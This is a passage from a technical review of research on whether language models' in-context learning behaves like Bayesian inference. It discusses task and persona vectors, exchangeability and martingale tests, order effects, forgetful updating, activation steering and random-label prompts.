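Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks such as giving an antonym or a French translation. After one example, the weights on the task vectors identified the right task out of five no better than chance. After four examples, they identified it at least 97 percent of the time, and after 20, the average weight on the right task was about 0.95.

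The researchers used artificial tasks as the new ones, such as repeating a word twice or spelling an answer backwards. In 11 of the 12 models, the hidden states for these tasks overlapped little with the 12 familiar task vectors. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where even ordinary prose overlapped with them considerably. The low overlap in the other models is consistent with a separate mechanism for new tasks, but a familiar task might overlap just as little with the others if its own vector were left out of the set. This control is needed before comparing the result with the small networks.

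The test closest to a mixed prompt uses personas, a setting from Bigelow and colleagues. Each prompt lists statements that a certain kind of person would make and ends with "Another statement about myself:". The personas were a psychopath, someone interested in science and an agreeable person. The researchers built a vector for each persona from prompts with 128 statements, then measured the weight on each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a new list of statements grew. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95.

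Both ends of that range follow largely from the method. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so each weight is one third by construction. With 128, the prompt is like those used to define the persona vector, so a weight near 1 mainly shows that the vector is reproducible. The values in between are more informative. For psychopathy, the next table compares them with two simple predictions that are not in the paper. One is a posterior over single personas in which every statement counts as equally strong evidence, and the other is a per-example mixture. Each has one adjustable number, chosen to match the measurement at four statements.

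| Statements | Measured weight | Posterior over single personas | Per-example mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The measured weight rises much more slowly than the posterior, and more slowly than the mixture until the very end. This may be because later statements count for less, as in Bigelow and colleagues' model, or because the scale is wrong for shorter prompts, since all the reference vectors came from long ones. Yan and colleagues call the persona result qualitative because nobody knows the correct posterior. Either way, these weights, unlike the dice network's, shouldn't be read as probabilities.

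Each sequence for the small networks had only one task, but the researchers did mix personas in Llama's prompts. They gave Llama lists of 32 statements, some from the psychopath and the rest from the person interested in science, and varied the psychopath's share from none to all. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with that share, with a correlation of 0.985.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a proportional response than it looks, because a step function (0 below one half, 0.5 at one half and 1 above it) would have a correlation of 0.965 at the seven shares Yan and colleagues tested. Their claim depends on the individual values lying close to a straight line, as they say the values do. If so, the result doesn't fit a posterior over single personas. Even at the slow rate fitted in the table, such a posterior should give a persona a weight of about 93 percent when three-quarters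 of the statements come from it.

This makes it the best measurement of a graded internal representation for a prompt with mixed sources. But it comes from the sixth of 32 layers, and in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the personas were already distinguishable at the first layer. The researchers point out that a single attention layer can compute a pooled summary of the statements. A hidden state that early might hold only the average content of the list, before the model has formed anything like a belief about who is speaking. Settling this would require checking whether the statements the model then writes follow the same straight line.

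### Adding up the examples

Attention computes weighted averages, so it is a natural suspect for how a prompt's task vector comes about. Wang and colleagues tested this one example at a time in six Gemma and Llama models. They blocked the last token's attention to every example except one and extracted the function vector. Doing this for each example gave them a set of small function vectors, which they tried to add up to that of the whole prompt:

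$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

They used the same weights $w_i$ for every prompt in a batch, so an example's weight could depend on its position but not its content.

In their main model, Gemma-2 2B, the sum explained on average at least 87.5 percent of the variation in the full vector. Injecting the sum into a prompt without examples also restored most of the accuracy that the full vector restored. Neither result was guaranteed, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt. Removing an example can change all of them, even though attention is a weighted sum once the weights are fixed.

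Much of the fit doesn't depend on having the right examples. When the small vectors came from other prompts, their sum often still explained 70 to 80 percent. All prompts for one task have similar function vectors, so any one of them can largely reconstruct the others. The evidence for addition is the improvement over that baseline. In a small check with 20 examples per prompt, the sum explained between 69 and 90 percent.

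The weights are more informative when some examples are ambiguous. "let → let" fits both the past-tense task and copying the word, while "make → made" fits only the past tense. The table shows the weights for five-example prompts in which only the second and fourth examples were unambiguous. For the first row, the researchers prevented the examples from attending to one another.

| | First | Second (clear) | Third | Fourth (clear) | Fifth |
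|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Normal model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the examples are isolated from one another, later ones mostly have more influence. In the normal model, where examples can exchange information, the two clear examples dominate. In prompts with ten examples, allowing this exchange raised the share of these heads' attention on the clear examples from 32 to 61 percent. The researchers traced most of the benefit to changes in where the heads attend, and less of it to changes in the information they take from those positions.

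Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain task superposition. They found no sign of a winner-take-all process where the function vector forms, though they leave open the possibility that tasks compete in later layers. Each of their prompts, like each dice sequence, had one underlying task. Their ambiguous examples also fit a second task, but none contradicts the first.

### Whether a weighted sum is a posterior

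The preference for clear examples agrees with Bayes' rule. An example that is equally likely under two tasks leaves the odds between them unchanged, so it should not influence the choice. In other respects, a weighted sum behaves differently from a posterior.

Suppose every example is clear and gets the same attention. If a share $s$ of them comes from task A, with vector $\theta_A$, and the rest from task B, attention produces

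$$s\,\theta_A + (1-s)\,\theta_B.$$

The number of examples no longer appears, just as it didn't in the hand-built transformer's average. Recovering the posterior under single-concept averaging would again require a multiplier that grows with the prompt's length.

This kind of attention is therefore closer to an estimate of proportions, which a per-example mixture needs, than to a posterior over single tasks. It isn't a full Bayesian estimate, because the sum contains no prior and doesn't represent the estimate's uncertainty. The fitted weights also aren't probabilities, since some are slightly negative, though that may only be a side effect of fitting several small vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

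Two observations complicate the simple formula. First, examples attend to earlier examples, so in a mixed prompt an example of the rarer task might get less weight because it conflicts with the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' prompts can't show whether this happens. Second, Li and colleagues found that task vectors in Gemma 3 vary less from prompt to prompt as the number of examples grows. Averaging noisy contributions would reduce the variation, but so would a posterior that is becoming more certain. In some Qwen3 models, the variation grew instead.

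Lengthening the prompt at a fixed mixing ratio could distinguish these possibilities, as it can for output probabilities. The hidden state should move to a corner if its weights are a posterior over single tasks, and stay where it is if they are an average. Yan and colleagues' mixed persona prompts all had 32 statements, so they don't test this.

Xiong and colleagues' small network responded proportionally to mixed prompts, although each of its training prompts had only one task. A theorem in Wang and colleagues' appendix is relevant to this puzzle. It covers a one-layer transformer trained on two tasks, with one task per prompt and answers of +1 or −1. Training minimises the squared error plus two penalties, one on the size of the examples' vectors and one on the steepest slope of the function that turns the combined vector into an answer. In the best solution, clear examples of the two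 tasks have exactly opposite vectors, ambiguous examples get no attention when clear ones are present, and the answer changes linearly between the two vectors.

The paper doesn't apply this solution to mixed tasks, but it is easy to extend. With 12 clear examples of A, 8 of B and equal attention to each example, the combined vector is $0.6\,\theta_A - 0.4\,\theta_A = 0.2\,\theta_A$. If the query's answer is +1 under A and −1 under B, the output is 0.2, apart from some shrinkage due to the penalties. This matches the average of the two answers when A has a weight of 60 percent. An S-shaped function with the same end points would be steeper in the middle, which the slope penalty rules out.

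A preference for smooth functions could therefore produce a proportional response without mixed prompts in training or a prior over mixtures. But ordinary training has no explicit penalty of this kind, and a language model's output passes through a softmax, which the theorem doesn't cover.

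## Tests of whether pretrained models are coherent Bayesians

Nobody knows a pretrained model's prior, so its behaviour can be described as Bayesian by choosing a prior that fits. Suppose a model gives A's answer a probability of 80 percent after 12 examples of task A and 8 of task B. Single-concept averaging predicts this if the learner assumes 20 percent noise. A per-example mixture also predicts it if the prior is equivalent to having already seen 24 examples of A and one of B. For a model trained on internet text, a Bayesian curve fitted afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the model is Bayesian. Feder and Urbanke avoided this problem with their coin networks because they chose the training data and could fix the Bayesian predictions in advance.

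Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) responded to this difficulty in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by testing properties that must hold under any prior.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Take the box with a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time. Someone draws one coin and tosses it twice. Averaging over the two coins gives these probabilities:

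| First toss | Second toss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.406 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.219 |
| Tails | Heads | 0.219 |
| Tails | Tails | 0.156 |

If a coin is drawn from a box and flipped repeatedly, heads then tails is exactly as likely as tails then heads. More generally, reordering the flips doesn't change a sequence's probability, whatever coins are in the box and whatever the prior over them. Sequences with this property are called exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse for unlimited sequences, which is that any exchangeable sequence of flips can be described by some prior over coins. An experimenter can therefore test whether a model's predictions match those of some prior by checking whether order affects the probabilities it assigns, without observing its posterior.

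The table also shows that each toss has the same probability of heads, 0.625, in line with the martingale property. For observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, the property requires

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

for every $k$. The right-hand side is the prediction that the learner expects to make after $k-1$ more tosses.

Falck and colleagues derive two checks from this equation. The drift check asks a model to continue a sequence many times and compares the average outcome at early and late positions. The dependence check looks for a subtler fault. Given everything up to toss $m$, the next toss and a later one have the same distribution, so their difference averages zero. It still averages zero after multiplication by something already known, such as toss $m$ itself (with heads as 1 and tails as 0):

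$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z_{m+k+1}-Z_{m+1})\,Z_m\big]=0.$$

A gambler might think that heads has a probability of 40 percent after heads and 60 percent after tails. If the gambler also thinks the first toss is fair, these beliefs give heads a probability of 50 percent at every position, so they pass the drift check. But they give a probability of 20 percent that the first and second tosses are both heads, and 26 percent that the first and third are, so they fail the dependence check.

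The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. For example, suppose a learner starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and halves its old counts before adding each new toss. Its predictions depend on the order of the tosses, because it gives heads a probability of 37.5 percent after heads then tails, but 62.5 percent after tails then heads. Yet it passes both martingale checks. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 75 percent. Another head would raise this to 87.5 percent and a tail would lower it to 37.5 percent, and the average of the two, weighted by the learner's probabilities for the next toss, is still 75 percent. A model can therefore pass the martingale checks and still give far too much weight to recent examples.

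### Tests on coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They compared each model's statistics with the 95 percent range from a Bayesian reference model sampled using the same procedure.

| Data in the prompt | Observations | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, 30, 50 or 70% heads | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
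| The same coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The reference model needs a prior of its own, but the researchers say the choice of prior should matter little, because with enough data, all Bayesian models that meet certain regularity conditions give nearly the same statistics. In one coin test, they replaced a uniform prior with one that added ten imaginary tosses, all landing the same way, and the range moved by about 0.0001. But the regularity conditions exclude a learner that considers only a few separate hypotheses, such as "always task A" and "always task B". Such a learner still has the martingale property, but its statistics could vary from run to run by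 a different amount than the reference model's.

They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as the prompt gets longer. They had each model continue a sequence of fair coin tosses many times, estimated the coin's bias from each continuation, and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 but came closer to the Bayesian rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3.

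Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They allowed for approximation by relying mainly on short continuations and removing outliers, because a model with a 1 percent chance of losing track of the task at each step will do so at least once in 63 percent of 100-step continuations. However, most of the models nearly pass the short coin test, so the evidence for the conclusion comes from the longer continuations and the other two kinds of data. The researchers deliberately chose small artificial problems, and all the models are now several generations old.

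### What a violation rules out

A language model defines one probability distribution over whole texts, and its next-token probabilities follow from that distribution by the rules of probability. Averaging over the model's own continuations therefore can't produce a contradiction. A violation of the martingale property means only that the model predicts later positions will differ from earlier ones, which a Bayesian might also predict.

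The learner that allows a 5 percent chance of a new task after every example follows Bayes' rule exactly but fails the drift check. After ten examples of A, it gives A's answer a probability of 90 percent on the next query, but only 66 percent on the tenth query from now, because the task may have changed by then. The tests therefore count only against Bayesian learning that treats the examples as exchangeable.

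Order often matters in ordinary text, so a model should not always treat the parts of a text as exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, point out that we might expect a set of question-and-answer pairs to be exchangeable, but not the tokens within them. A transformer also receives each token's position, so it has to learn when to ignore order.

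Some models learn when the order of earlier trials matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. The predictions hardly changed in a task about which of three objects is the odd one out, where the order carries no information, but they did change in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous choice.

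However, if the appeal to ordinary text lets the prior include any dependence on order, then every language model is Bayesian relative to its own distribution, and no test could refute the claim.

### Do the checks apply to mixed prompts?

These tests apply to a mixed prompt if the experimenter shuffles its examples and draws the queries in the same way throughout. Single-concept averaging and the per-example mixture both treat such examples as exchangeable, so a clear violation would count against both. If a model passed, the tests would not show which of the two it follows, because both have the martingale property.

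Fixing the number of examples per task, as Xiong and colleagues did, introduces a small complication. A learner that knew the design would expect the task that had appeared less often so far to come next. The order is still exchangeable, but de Finetti's theorem no longer applies exactly because the sequence has a fixed length. The tests do not cover prompts that present one task in a block and then another. Falck and colleagues did not mix tasks, so the violations they found are only indirect evidence about mixed prompts.

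### Measuring the cost of order effects

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much it matters. They measure the extra log loss that a model incurs compared with a Bayesian predictor, and divide it into two parts:

$$\text{average loss of single orders} = \text{loss of the order-averaged prediction} + \text{cost of using one order}.$$

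Suppose the Bayesian probability is 50 percent, and a model gives 40 percent for one order of the examples and 60 percent for the reverse. The average matches the Bayesian probability, but using either order alone adds about 0.03 bits of expected log loss per prediction.

They tested Qwen2.5 models on sequences of two or four symbols. The Bayesian reference allows the symbols to occur in any proportions, like the any-coin learner. After 256 symbols, the extra loss was small:

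| Model | Two symbols | Four symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

(These figures mix 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions, to prevent very large losses.)

A non-Bayesian rule might fit as well, so the researchers also compared the models' predictions with the observed frequencies. After four symbols, the predictions, averaged over orderings, were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies. The add-one rule fitted about as well as the Bayesian reference, but that rule is the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior.

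The same rule, with tasks in place of symbols, gives the per-example mixture's prediction for a mixed prompt. The result shows that pretrained models can respond correctly to counts of visible symbols, but it doesn't show that they do the same with tasks, which they first have to infer.

"Bayesian in expectation" would also be a weak standard for a mixed prompt if it referred only to the prediction averaged over example orders, since a model that follows the last example's task would roughly match the task proportions on average. Suppose one task has 60 percent of the examples. If a model gives 95 percent to whichever task came last, its loss on individual orders would be, on average, over one bit higher than that of a learner that always gives the majority task 60 percent. Measuring the loss separately for each order, as Chlon and colleagues do for symbols, would reveal this difference.

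They trace much of the order effect to position information. In one experiment they left the tokens of a Qwen2.5-7B prompt unchanged but restarted the position numbers at each example. The variance between example orders fell by a factor of 21, and the loss rose slightly. In a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without position information, the predictions did not depend on order. The researchers conclude that violations come from the position encoding, not the architecture. This conclusion is too strong, because their networks pooled all the positions before predicting, whereas an ordinary language model processes text from left to right, which can also make its predictions depend on order. The order variance in the small networks with position encodings was also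 at most about a millionth, compared with 0.005 in Qwen2.5-7B. Position encoding makes order effects possible, but what a model learns in training probably determines their size.

### Short memories

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models, including some with 1 to 12 billion parameters, predict coin tosses. Every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had been through instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests. Example tosses in the prompt worked better. Three improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's true bias.

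The experiment closest to a mixed prompt used 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, followed by 50 tosses of one that lands heads 25 percent of the time. The researchers fitted each model's predictions with a forgetful learner, which multiplies its old counts by a factor $\gamma$ before each new toss. The ordinary any-coin Bayesian has $\gamma = 1$, and the learner that halves its counts has $\gamma = 0.5$. In a long sequence, the latest toss has a weight of $1-\gamma$.

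| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Weight on the latest toss |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. For some models the discount is large. A Bayesian who allows for any bias in the coin would give each of 100 tosses a weight of about 1 percent. The models might discount earlier tosses less if the coin never changed, because a learner that had noticed the change would have good reason to discount the tosses before it.

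If models treat tasks as they treat tosses, a short memory could explain part of the proportional response. Even a model with $\gamma = 0.47$, which relies mostly on the last example or two, would match the mixing ratio on average in randomly ordered prompts.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer a multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with its earlier answers left in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the sequence with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift.

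The researchers argue that the violations are largely temporary in this setting. The drift check tests only whether the average is stable, and they note that this isn't sufficient to establish the martingale property. A model that settled on one answer in each run and kept repeating it would also have a stable average. The early drift may partly reflect the unusual request, because a list of repeated answers to one question is not a set of independent observations.

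### When models can reason first

Newer models do much better if they can write out their reasoning before answering. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave six models a few numbers from a bell curve and a sentence stating a prior for its mean. When the prior was precise, the sentence helped an ideal Bayesian as much as about 35 extra numbers would. No model gained a third of that benefit without reasoning, but four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the ideal Bayesian when they reasoned first.

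Another version of the test required Bayesian averaging over two hypotheses. The prompt stated that the sentence had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the ideal predictor had to judge from the numbers whether to believe it. The sentence now helped the ideal predictor as much as 5.0 extra numbers would, compared with 0.3 for a predictor that ignored that evidence. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor when they used reasoning, but without it the sentence helped them only about as much as one extra number.

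*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same contrast when models had to identify an animal from yes-or-no questions or classify invented proteins from measurements. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, and did far better when they could reason and run code. A model that reasons in writing can carry out Bayes' rule as arithmetic, so its success is not evidence that the probabilities of an immediate answer, which the mixed-prompt experiments measure, come from the same calculation.

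### Sharp changes and model selection

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can usefully describe a system even if the system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. In two studies, Eric Bigelow and colleagues take this approach and look for the Bayesian model that best describes language models' behaviour.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 repeating patterns of heads and tails, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process had produced them. When the sequence was short, the model confidently answered that it was random. Beyond a certain length, which differed between patterns, the model confidently answered that it was not. The researchers interpret these sharp changes as model selection, in which the model uses only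 the most probable hypothesis. They expect averaging to produce a gradual change.

But averaging can also produce an S-shaped curve. A random process gives each toss a probability of one half, while the correct pattern predicts it with certainty, so every toss doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the pattern, the probability of answering "not random" is:

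| Tosses seen | Averaging | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 0% |
| 9 | 34% | 0% |
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 11 | 67% | 100% |
| 14 | 94% | 100% |

Selection predicts a jump at a single toss, whereas averaging predicts a change spread over about eight tosses. An S-shaped curve alone doesn't distinguish selection from averaging, but it does count against a per-example mixture with a uniform prior, which predicts a fast initial rise that then levels off.

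GPT-3.5 avoided long runs when researchers asked it to generate random coin tosses. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, since a learner who knows the coin's bias should treat the tosses as independent. The model may instead have learned how people write sequences that look random.

### Steering as a change of prior

The later study by Bigelow and colleagues (2025) examines personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt contains up to 128 questions with answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and the researchers measure how often the model's next answer also fits. They combine these prompts with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden state. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts.

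Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the forgetting factor). In Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the sum of a prior term and an evidence term. Examples contribute evidence, and steering adds the same amount however many examples there are, so it acts like a change in the prior.

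With made-up values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the persona reaches even odds after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples to 16.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average across five personas. It also predicted how many examples the model would need to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. These are strong results for four parameters, and the effects of examples and steering could easily have turned out not to be additive. However, any system that adds up influences and passes the total through an S-shaped function would behave the same way. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which hide differences between prompts.

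The exponent $\alpha$ matters for mixed prompts. Single-concept averaging with a fixed noise level requires $\alpha=0$, because each example contributes equal evidence and the log-odds grow linearly. Under a per-example mixture with a uniform prior, the log-odds after $N$ examples of one task are $\log(N+1)$, which eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of $N$. An $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 therefore describes growth slower than linear but faster than logarithmic.

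All the examples in these prompts matched the persona. Extending the formula to mixed prompts would require another assumption about conflicting examples. Yan and colleagues found that persona weights rose almost linearly with the mixing ratio, which is a reason to be cautious about extending it.

### Prompts with random labels

Earlier, much-discussed evidence for latent concepts came from Min and colleagues, who in 2022 tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. When they replaced the answer in each example with a random choice from the possible answers, accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above the accuracy without examples. It fell by up to 16 percentage points when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answers with random English words.

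On the Bayesian account, the topic of the inputs, the set of labels and the format are all evidence about the task, so the model can often recognise the task even when the inputs are paired with the wrong labels.

With two possible labels, a random-label prompt is also a mixed prompt, because about half its examples fit the usual labelling and half fit the reverse. When there are 16 examples, the reverse fits at least four more of them than the usual labelling does in 23 percent of prompts. With 5 percent noise, single-concept averaging then gives odds of at least 130,321 to 1 against the usual labelling, before counting the prior. The model could stay accurate on those prompts only if its prior favoured the usual labelling even more strongly, or if it gave the labels little weight. A per-example mixture could stay accurate on most of them with a preference for the usual labelling worth only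 a handful of examples. Its confidence would fall, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Later findings show that models do use the labels. GPT-3 learned an artificial task that mapped sports to animals and vegetables to sports, which it could hardly have recognised from pretraining. When Bigelow and colleagues consistently swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the new meanings more often as it saw more examples. When Kirsanov and colleagues swapped emotion labels, however, accuracy was low whether answers were scored by the original or the swapped meanings. Many consistently swapped labels can overcome the meanings a model learned in pretraining. Random labels may do little damage because they don't consistently support any alternative to those meanings.
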